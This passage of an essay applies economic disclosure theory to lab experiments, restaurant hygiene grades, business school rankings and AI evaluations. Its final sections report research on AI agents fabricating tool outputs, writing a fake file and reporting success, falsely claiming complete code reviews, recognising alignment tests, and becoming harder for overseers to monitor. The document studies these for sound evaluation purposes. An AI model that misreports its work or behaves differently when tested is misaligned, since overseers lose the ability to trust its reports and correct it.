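| Average number hidden | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Unraveling started from the top, as the theory predicts, but stopped partway. Senders hid a 2 about half the time or more, and without feedback this was a good choice, since receivers who heard nothing guessed above 2 on average. Senders seemed to know this, because when the experimenters asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, their answers were close. Receivers were less accurate about senders, and underestimated how often senders disclosed a 2 or a 3.

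Feedback nearly stopped receivers from guessing too high after silence. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, their guesses after silence averaged 1.50, and the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Without feedback and with fixed roles, their guesses still averaged 2.18 when the hidden numbers averaged 1.59. Raising the payoffs tenfold did not make receivers' errors significantly less costly, and showing players how often everyone had disclosed each number did not lower receivers' guesses. Receivers seem to need to see their own mistakes repeatedly before they become skeptical.

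### A second number

Farina and Leccese then asked whether a second number would change this. They recruited 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played with one number and half with two, for 50 rounds, in fixed roles and without feedback. The theory predicts no more disclosure with two numbers than with one, and perhaps less, because in one equilibrium senders with the six weakest pairs stay silent. Farina and Leccese expected more disclosure with two, reasoning that a receiver who sees one number next to a blank would more easily work out why the other is missing.

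| Number | Disclosed in the one-number game | Disclosed in the two-number game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| All | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Disclosure rose, and the increase came from the low numbers. The evidence is strongest for a 2 and weaker for a 1. The small differences for 3, 4 and 5 could easily be due to chance.

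Senders with two numbers disclosed more numbers on average than senders with one, but they disclosed everything less often. They showed both numbers in 47% of rounds, exactly one in 37%, and neither in 17%, whereas senders with only one number showed it in 57%. When two-number senders showed only one, it was the higher of the two 78% of the time. In about half of these cases the hidden number was above 1, which should not happen in equilibrium.

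To find out why senders disclosed more, Farina and Leccese asked them during the last 20 rounds what they thought receivers would guess, and paid them for accurate answers.

| | Guess that senders expected | Receivers' actual guess | Average number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-number game, number hidden | 1.98 | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| Two-number game, both hidden | 1.97 | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Two-number game, one hidden | 1.75 | 2.60 | 1.83 |

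Senders thought that hiding one number while showing the other would look especially suspicious, but receivers were no more suspicious than in the one-number game and, if anything, more generous. Even after seeing one number, they thought there was a fair chance that the hidden one was higher. They seem to have treated the sender's decision to show one number as unrelated to the decision to hide the other.

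Senders therefore disclosed more low numbers than was good for them. A sender who showed a 2 got a guess of about 2, but hiding it would have got him about 2.6 on average. Since nobody received feedback, senders couldn't discover this. With feedback, they might have gone back to hiding their 2s, or receivers might have become as skeptical as senders feared. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen first.

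### What the second number leaves untested

The experiment shows that a second attribute doesn't by itself make people more secretive. But it leaves out senders' uncertainty about what receivers like, which makes silence attractive in Bond and Zeng's model. Everybody knew that the two numbers counted equally, and every receiver wanted an accurate guess, so senders didn't have to wonder whether a receiver would dislike what they disclosed.

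The payoffs gave senders with one high and one low number a reason to stay silent together. A sender with a 1 and a 5 gets 40.4 points on average if the receiver knows both numbers. If only senders with (1,5) and (5,1) stayed silent, the receiver would guess 3 for each number, and these senders would get 57.2. But senders with (1,1) or (1,2) can also stay silent, which would lower the guesses. Senders could also show a single number, and those with a 5 nearly always showed it, whatever their other number was.

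A closer test of the theory would remove the weak pairs and let senders show both numbers or neither. The experimenter could also give each receiver a private preference for one of the numbers, so that senders don't know how receivers weigh them. If the theory is right, senders should then disclose less, with the largest drop among those with lopsided pairs.

### Incentives that form a cycle

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied the senders' incentives instead. They ran 21 sessions with 354 participants, mostly engineering and science students, who played 3,690 games in all. The sender was equally likely to hold two yellow cards, two blue cards or one of each. He could show both cards, one or none, and the receiver tried to identify his hand. She earned 3 if she was right and 0 otherwise. The sender also earned 3 or 0, but the hands he wanted her to guess differed from session to session. Both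 players saw the full result after every round.

Senders who wanted the receiver to know the truth showed both cards about 95% of the time, compared with 5% for those who wanted the receiver to believe they held a different hand. Receivers identified the hand in 80% of games without a cycle and 62% of games with one. A receiver with no information would be right a third of the time.

The cycle may not explain the whole difference, because the games with cycles also had more senders with something to hide. In games without a cycle, receivers were right 96% of the time when only one hand gave the sender a reason to hide. When two hands did, accuracy fell to 73% overall and 50% after silence. So receivers had trouble even in some of these games where full disclosure was an equilibrium.

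One of the games with a cycle is especially relevant to lopsided types, because senders with two yellows want to pass for senders with two blues, and vice versa. Senders with a mixed hand want the receiver to know the truth. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, because the receiver can attribute silence to a mixed hand, the worst-case type.

Receivers treated a silent sender as having a mixed hand only 8% of the time. This was sensible, because senders with mixed hands had every reason to show their cards and almost always did. Silence therefore usually meant two cards of the same color. Receivers had to guess which color, and they were right 51% of the time. Senders at the two extremes stayed silent and those in the middle disclosed, as Bond and Zeng predict, but the cause here was a conflict of interest rather than uncertainty about the receiver's tastes.

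These laboratory results support treating whether full disclosure is possible and whether silence is stable as separate questions. A worst-case type existed, every sender could prove his hand, and players had 20 or 30 rounds of feedback. They still ended up close to a pool of opposites, because full disclosure required receivers to believe something about silence that their experience contradicted.

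### Hiding evidence and selecting it

A sender with many attributes may not need to stay silent if he can choose which ones to show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared the two strategies. In their experiment, the sender knows the true state and sees *N* pieces of evidence about it, each informative but noisy. He can show the receiver up to *K* of them. She tries to guess the state, and he wants her guess to be high.

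When the number of results the sender has (*N*) equals the number he can show (*K*), he can mislead the receiver only by leaving a space blank. When *N* is larger, he can fill every space with his best results. The experiment tested *K* values of 1 and 3, each with *N* equal to *K*, 10 and 50.

When senders had only as many pieces of evidence (*N*) as spaces to show them (*K*), they often concealed bad evidence, as in earlier experiments. When they had more evidence than spaces, they rarely left a space blank and instead selected the most favorable evidence. Receivers became more skeptical as *N* rose, so they understood that senders were choosing what to show. They were still too optimistic, and their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common.

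The state in this experiment is a single number, so receivers aren't judging separate attributes that they might weigh differently. But the finding matters for any sender who has many results and room to report only a few. If he has 50 results and already reports three, a rule requiring him to report three does little. *K* and *N* were also common knowledge in the experiment. Outside the laboratory, a receiver may not know how many results the sender could have shown, which gives her even less reason to be suspicious of three good ones.

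### Salad dressings

Before American law made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to print one. According to the summary in *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016), Mathios (2000) found that many low-fat dressings carried a label and most fattier ones did not. Fat content also varied a good deal among the unlabeled dressings. This variation is a puzzle for the simple theory, because the leanest unlabeled dressings should have gained by adding a label.

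The makers of the leanest dressings were the ones who disclosed, and differences in taste don't easily explain this. Some buyers want less fat and others want a richer dressing, but if makers were unsure which kind of buyer they faced, Bond and Zeng's model would predict silence from the makers of both the leanest and the richest dressings.

The two familiar explanations, labeling costs and inattentive buyers, fit better. If a label costs something, only dressings below some level of fat will carry one, and the fat content of the unlabeled dressings will vary. Inattentive buyers would have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues use the fat in salad dressing as an example of an attribute that buyers get little feedback on, because they can't tell how much fat a dressing contains by eating it. In their experiment, receivers without feedback never became skeptical enough of senders who stayed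 silent.

### Restaurants that keep quiet about an A

Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and the manager must decide before the inspection whether the county may post the grade online. The county posts the detailed findings online either way, so anyone who looks them up can work out the grade of a restaurant that declined.

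Bederson and colleagues collected about 65,000 inspections under this system. Managers agreed to post the grade in only 58% of them. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A. Among restaurants with a B, those with fewer violations were more likely to post, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to post than those that only just qualified. Restaurants with an A were also less likely to post if they had better reviews on Yelp or better past inspections.

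The researchers attribute this reversal to countersignaling, in which the best senders stay silent to set themselves apart from middling ones eager to prove themselves. Countersignaling requires a coarse grade and a second source of information. For example, suppose excellent, decent and dirty restaurants are equally common and worth 10, 6 and 0 to diners. Excellent and decent restaurants both get an A. Reviews are always good for excellent restaurants, good half the time for decent ones and never good for dirty ones.

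In one equilibrium, only decent restaurants post their grade. Diners value a restaurant with a posted A at 6, a silent one with good reviews at 10 and a silent one with bad reviews at 0. An excellent restaurant can count on good reviews, so it gets 10 by staying silent. A decent one would get 10 or 0 with equal probability if it stayed silent, for an average of 5, so it posts its A and gets 6. In another equilibrium, excellent restaurants post their grades too, because diners assume that a silent restaurant with good reviews is merely decent.

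Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* focuses on the restaurants that post and examines whether diners take boasting as bad news. Most other explanations address why diners don't take silence as bad news.

Neither account requires diners to disagree about what they want. Everyone prefers a clean kitchen, and the reviews matter because they provide more evidence of quality. The pattern therefore gives little support to the idea that restaurants stay quiet because of uncertainty about how diners weigh the dimensions of quality.

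Other explanations account for some of the missing grades but have more trouble with the reversal. A manager who can't reach the owner may decline, but it isn't clear why this would happen more often in the cleanest kitchens, unless they are also the busiest. Managers may also decline because they don't know what the inspector will find, but those with the cleanest kitchens should be the most confident of an A. If diners never looked at the county's website, posting would be pointless for every restaurant, not only the cleanest.

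The closest alternative explanation to countersignaling is that diners already trust a restaurant with excellent reviews, so a posted grade adds nothing. Silence would then be harmless, whereas under countersignaling it helps the restaurant. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence on how diners respond to a missing grade, as well as on which restaurants post one.

### Business schools with many rankings

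Business schools have much more to choose from when deciding what to disclose. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2015) compared the websites of 240 American schools in 2012 with 38 published rankings. Some rankings covered whole schools, and others covered a specialty, such as finance, or a group of schools, such as part-time programs in one region. The table groups schools by their overall position in *U.S. News & World Report*. The last column covers an accreditation that doesn't rank schools and that almost every school in the study had.

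| Position in *U.S. News* | Shows any ranking | Shows an overall ranking | Shows a specialty ranking | Mentions accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 7% | 20% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 38% | 63% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 14% | 66% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| No overall rank | 66% | 17% | 42% | 78% |

Schools in the middle were the most likely to show a ranking, and those at the top were by far the least likely. Bond and Zeng's model has a similar pattern, but its explanation doesn't fit these schools. In the model, senders at both extremes fear a receiver who dislikes what they have, whereas few applicants would probably be put off by a school's being third in the country.

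Luca and Smith favor countersignaling as the explanation for why some business schools don't show their rankings. Cost is an unlikely reason, since adding a line to a website costs almost nothing. They also estimate that a school with twice as many mentions in *The New York Times* was about three percentage points less likely to show a ranking, even after allowing for its position.

But countersignaling works best when grades are coarse, and a rank is exact. A school in 40th place can't claim to be third, so the third-ranked school doesn't need silence to distinguish itself. It may keep quiet simply because applicants already know how good it is. Luca and Smith reply that rankings are still informative at the top, since they affect applications even there. Countersignaling is more plausible for the accreditation, which schools of very different quality share, although a famous school may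 simply have better things to put on its front page.

Having several attributes matters more for which rankings the schools show. The published rankings disagree enough that 15 different schools appeared in the top ten of at least one of five overall rankings, so a school has some freedom to pick the list that places it highest. Schools with a mediocre overall position often showed a specialty ranking instead. None of the top 50 mentioned being on *Princeton Review*'s unordered list of about 300 good schools, while 30% of those with no overall rank did. This is the kind of selection that Farina and colleagues studied, with 38 possible results and room to show only a few.

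The schools were also vague about the rankings they did show. Of those that mentioned a ranking, 72% left out some detail, for instance by writing "top 20" when they were in 20th place. Grossman's skeptical buyer of apples would read "top 20" as 20th. The fact that so many schools do this suggests they expect less careful readers. Such readers would also explain why schools benefit from choosing which rankings to show, since the missing rankings are public and an applicant could look them up.

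### Health plans

*Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (Jin, 2005) is a study of health maintenance organizations, a type of American health plan. Jin and colleagues cite it as an example of voluntary disclosure that is far from complete. Luca and Smith cite it as evidence that disclosure depends on how much competition a firm faces.

In Sun's model, a plan that is strong on some services and weak on others has a reason to stay silent. But incomplete disclosure alone doesn't show that plans were hiding uneven quality.

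The link with competition suggests that rivalry affects disclosure, as it does in Hotz and Xiao's model, where firms sometimes stay silent to avoid a price war. Cost may be another reason for silence, since even a plan with nothing to hide may not want to pay to collect and report data.

Comparing plans with the same average quality could show whether they stay silent because of cost or to hide an imbalance. If only cost matters, balanced and lopsided plans should disclose equally often, but if plans want to hide an imbalance, the lopsided ones should disclose less often.

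## How many dimensions AI evaluations measure

Developers and outside evaluators describe an AI model with dozens of scores, mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they can run on any model. If the models that did best on one benchmark also did best on all the others, a single number would be enough to rank them, and disclosure would unravel as in the guessing game. Researchers have studied how closely scores on different tests correlate across models, and the results differ between tests of what models can do and tests of how safely they behave.

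### One component from many scores

Principal component analysis replaces a list of scores with weighted sums of those scores, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as a single sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. When two tests have the same spread and correlate positively, the first component amounts to their average and the second to the gap between them. Suppose four models get these scores:

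| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| L | 25 | 55 | 40 | −15 |
| M | 75 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| N | 75 | 85 | 80 | −5 |

The averages have a variance of 500 and the half-gaps a variance of 125, so the first component explains 500/625, or 80%, of the total variance. Even so, the average doesn't determine every comparison, since M has a higher average than L but L does better on test 2.

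Some studies use factor analysis instead. Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that a factor model separates what benchmarks share from the error specific to each one, while principal components include some of that error. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Capability scores

Earlier work had found that one factor dominates. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In their work on observational scaling laws, Ruan et al. (2024) used a few principal components of benchmark scores to predict models' performance on other tasks.

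Three studies from 2026 find much the same with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses factor analysis, while Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* report principal components. Zhu treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
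|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a more varied set of AI benchmarks, the first component explains a smaller share of the variance, about half, although the analysis had to fill in many missing scores. For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual share for human mental tests at 40–60%.

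These shares probably overstate how easily a buyer could rank the models available at any one time. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, so any study that covers several years will find high correlations. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own benchmark correlations, which have a median of 0.73. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero.

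The common factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began to release models specialized for reasoning. The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three components. The first would therefore explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

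Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors to count. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds several stable skills, while others find one general ability. Zhu, who puts the number of these skills at eight, notes that such counts depend heavily on the rule for choosing which factors to keep. His own rule keeps one. But when he used the other scores to predict a missing one on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, three factors did slightly better than a plain average, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. Three factors did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees.

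Epoch AI's second component is only borderline significant, but it is easy to interpret. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced math, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This leads Epoch AI to ask why scores rise together. A single ability might underlie them all, or developers might work on each skill separately because customers want all of them. In the second case, the common factor reflects how developers have chosen to spend their money, and a developer that specialized would produce a model with more uneven abilities.

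### How many pairs a common factor leaves unranked

Even when benchmark scores share a strong common factor, many pairs of models cannot be ranked without choosing weights for the benchmarks. The table gives the share of randomly chosen pairs in which each model beats the other on at least one benchmark, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that every two benchmarks have the same correlation.

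| Correlation | With 2 benchmarks | With 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.79 | 21% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 29% |

The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data is 0.79. With 12 benchmarks, this implies that the first component explains about 81% of the variance, close to the 79% he found. Yet in more than half of all pairs of models, neither model would win on every benchmark, because each extra benchmark gives the weaker model another chance to win. Many of those wins would be tiny, so an evaluator who ignored small differences could rank more of the pairs.

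### Safety scores

*Safetywashing* (2024) reported that around half of AI safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. As capability increased, scores for truthfulness rose and those for sycophancy and weaponization risk got worse, while scores for bias and calibration were mostly unrelated to it. Later studies have found that safety scores often don't agree with one another.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors in the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as follows:

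- **Refusal strictness.** Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful.
- **Truthfulness.** This had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).
- **Contextual harm.** This had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, and the researchers say they can't be sure it is a separate dimension.

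An average of the eight scores would therefore reward a model for refusing everything, since more of the benchmarks favor refusal than penalize it. A single benchmark may also measure several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that one factor can't explain how models answer the individual questions in HarmBench, a standard test of responses to harmful requests.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and reached similar conclusions. Scores on capability benchmarks agreed with one another whether or not the benchmarks were meant to measure the same skill. Scores on safety benchmarks often disagreed, even when the benchmarks shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal." Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

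Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers build the tests. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more alike if both used a language model as the grader than if both were meant to measure the same thing. So a new dimension in the data can reflect how the tests are graded rather than how the tested models behave.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a measure of general knowledge with several kinds of behavior in agents, which act through software tools. Taken together, its results and those of the other studies are mixed.

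| Wanted behavior | How it changes as capability rises | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Completing ordinary agent tasks | Rises (correlation of 0.60) | Wang and colleagues |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards | Little change in 21 models (0.08), some rise in 41 (0.34) | Wang and colleagues |
| Not resorting to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | Falls in 21 models (−0.44), less clearly in 40 (−0.16) | Wang and colleagues |
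| Protecting privacy and avoiding unsafe behavior | Falls strongly | Desai and colleagues |
| Answering ethics questions well | Rises | Desai and colleagues |
| Giving truthful answers | Rises, among models up to 2024 | *Safetywashing* |

A model can give a false answer because it doesn't know better, so more knowledge raises the truthfulness score without making the model more honest.

The figures for jailbreaks and blackmail are unstable. Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. A more reliable result may be that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on their developer. This suggests that safety depends partly on developers' choices, which an outsider can't infer from a capability score.

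### Models that neither dominate nor trail

Wang and colleagues publish scores for 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work. InjecAgent tests whether it ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Higher scores are safer. The table uses the R-Judge score that counts safe and unsafe records equally. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tests capability.

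| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 59% |
| Nova-Lite | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 54% |

DeepSeek-V3 is better than o3-mini at recognizing unsafe behavior but worse on the other two safety tests. Nova-Lite beats GPT-4.1 on all three but has much less scientific knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, perhaps partly because it is weak, since the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

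The 18 models form 153 pairs. On the three safety scores, 115 pairs (75%) have no overall winner. Three unrelated tests would be expected to give the same share, because one model would win all three only a quarter of the time. Adding GPQA raises the count to 124. Chance explains some of these disagreements between scores, because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and AgentHarm has only 44 tasks.

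No model in the group is worst on every test. Claude-3-Haiku has the lowest score on R-Judge, Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest on InjecAgent, and two Mistral models tie for the lowest on AgentHarm. To assume the worst about an unidentified model from this group, an evaluator would first have to decide which test mattered most to her.

Newer models still involve such trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

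That trade-off isn't inevitable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In more general tests, OpenAI found that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra is also more capable, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for Sol, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

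However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that overseers who read Astra's written reasoning are substantially less able to spot misbehavior than they were with Sol. Much of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. A customer who wants a capable assistant would probably still choose Astra, but an overseer who relies on reading a model's reasoning might not.

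### Skills that some evaluators want and others fear

Everyone would like a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so both attributes are vertical. Skill in biology is not vertical. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise on its biology questions. A researcher who needs help with an experiment gives that skill a positive weight, but an evaluator worried about biological weapons may give it a negative one. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that counts a model's usefulness on dual-use biology questions toward its risk score.

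When some people give an attribute a positive weight and others give it a negative one, a model can score higher on every attribute and still not be better for everyone. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for biology skill and 0.8 for reliability, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. A researcher who gives both attributes a weight of one half rates the models at 0.85 and 0.50. An evaluator who gives reliability the same weight but biology skill a weight of minus one half rates them at −0.05 and 0.20, so she prefers the second.

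Evaluators can also disagree about whether a higher score is good or bad, which can make two models easier to rank for some of them. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 stronger than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests but slightly worse on its audit for misaligned behavior. A company that wants to find flaws in its own software has to weigh Mythos 5.1's greater hacking skill against its slightly worse audit result. An evaluator who regards hacking skill purely as a danger would rate Opus 5 better on both.

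More often, though, a negative weight makes ranking harder, because when skills share a strong common factor, models with more of the skill the evaluator wants also tend to have more of the one she doesn't. If two skills have a correlation of 0.79 and she wants more of one and less of the other, the two things she wants have a correlation of −0.79. With normally distributed scores, the share of pairs she can't rank without weights then rises from 21% to 79%.

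### What correlation does to silence

Correlation also affects which systems would stay silent together. In the earlier example with a risk-averse sender, types (1,0) and (0,1) could stay silent along with (0,0) only if (0,0) made up at most half of the silent group. If each attribute is good in half of all systems and the two have a correlation of *ρ*, type (0,0) makes up (1 + *ρ*)/(3 − *ρ*) of the three types.

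| Correlation between the two attributes | Share of (0,0) among the silent types |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 8% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.79 | 81% |

Silence therefore stops being worthwhile once the correlation exceeds one third. When the correlation is as high as it typically is between capability scores, most silent systems would be bad at both things, so a system that is good at only one would do better to disclose. When the correlation is about −0.7, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, hardly any system is bad at both, and silence is a good way to avoid displeasing an evaluator whose priorities are unknown.

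The cutoff depends on why senders want to pool. The laptop seller who had to charge every buyer the same price would stay in a silent group even if (0,0) made up seven eighths of it. In this setting, he would stay silent at any correlation up to about 0.87.

A common factor also lets the receiver estimate a score she hasn't seen. In Zhu's data, a model's average on 11 benchmarks predicts its score on a missing one to within about half a standard deviation, so a sender who leaves out one capability score hides little. Safety scores are harder to predict from one another. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a model's truthfulness barely predicts how strictly it refuses harmful requests.

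## Whether an AI system reporting to an overseer fits the model

An overseer deciding whether to trust an AI system hears from two senders, the system and its developer. The system reports on its own work, for instance by listing the files it checked, and the developer reports on the system, for instance by publishing test results. If the system has uneven strengths, either sender might have the motive that types A and B had for staying silent together. But the theory also assumes that the sender knows its type, cannot lie, can stay silent and cares what the receiver concludes, and these assumptions fit developers much better than AI systems.

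### What an agent knows about its own work

An agent's transcript records every step it took, so the agent has the evidence to report accurately, but it doesn't always do so. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) looks at agents whose tools failed to return a value. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response announced the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest reports by about a factor of ten.

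In the theory, a sender with no information stays silent, but these agents made information up. An overseer who mistook this for strategic concealment would become more suspicious of the agents, when clearer error messages would help more.

Ignorance of a problem doesn't explain every case in which an agent fails to report it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents with broken tools and similar obstacles and found concealment in all of them. In its opening example, an agent fails to download a file, writes a fake one, saves it and reports success. The agent presumably registered that the file was missing, since it wrote a replacement.

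The transcript also leaves out much of what an overseer wants to know. It shows which files the agent opened, but not how the agent would behave in a situation it has never faced. The developer's tests may be better evidence of an attribute like resistance to misuse than anything the agent reports about itself.

### False claims of a complete review

In a disclosure game, an agent that skipped some files could not send the message "I read everything," but real agents that skip files often do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw at least one line that appeared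 in no other file. A language model then classified each report's claims about coverage.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

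The last three columns cover only the 774 of 1,140 runs in which the agent left a file unread. Even if every agent that read all the files said so, only 366 of the 775 claims of a complete review (47%) would have been true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

Grok-4.6 is most like the sender in the theory, since it usually kept quiet about a gap instead of denying it. If agents that finish a review normally say so, a skeptical reader can infer from this silence that something is missing. She can't make this inference with Opus 5, because it either admitted a gap or denied it.

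The overseer can make reports harder to fake by comparing them with the transcript. Suppose an agent claims to have read 40 files but skipped 10. Checking five of the 40 at random would catch at least one skipped file 78% of the time. Other parts of a report are harder to check, because a list of opened files doesn't show whether they are accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even when a task succeeds, the report may misdescribe what the agent observed, what its files contain or how the solution works.

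### Tests that a system can recognize

An overseer who can run her own tests doesn't have to wait for the system to disclose anything. The system can't avoid a test by staying silent, because a refusal to answer is itself a result. But a test of conduct is informative only if the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

That assumption is becoming harder to make. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

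A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure when models do act on it by examining their internal states. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being in a test was linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of those choices' effect on the model's behavior. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

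How much an overseer learns from a passed test depends on how often unsafe systems recognize tests. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all systems are safe and always behave well, while the other half misbehave unless they recognize a test. If the unsafe systems recognize 96% of tests, a pass raises the overseer's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to only 51%. If they recognize 43%, it rises to 70%. In the first case, a pass is almost as uninformative as silence, because nearly every system passes. More tests help if recognizing one doesn't affect the system's chance of recognizing another. An unsafe system that recognized 96% of such tests would pass all of a set of 50 only 13% of the time. But if it recognized every test of a certain style, passing 50 tests in that style would be no stronger evidence of safety than passing one.

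A high score on a test of skill proves that a system has at least that much ability, like Grossman's label stating that there are at least six apples. The system can deliberately do badly on a hard science problem, but it can't solve one that is beyond its ability unless the answer has leaked. Good behavior in a test doesn't establish a similar minimum.

### Language models as senders and receivers

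*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes *MixTalk*, a game in which language models play both sender and receiver. The sender privately knows 12 or 24 attributes of something like a job applicant or a used car, each with a value from 0 to 4. It can make claims about any number of them, but each claim lowers its score. The receiver can check a few claims, which lowers its own score, and then estimates every attribute. The sender is rewarded for high estimates of some attributes and accurate estimates of others. Half the attributes can't be checked. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses everything it would have gained by persuasion.

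The table shows how much each sender left out, with every attribute counted according to its importance.

| Sender | Omitted with 12 attributes | Omitted with 24 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52% | 77% |

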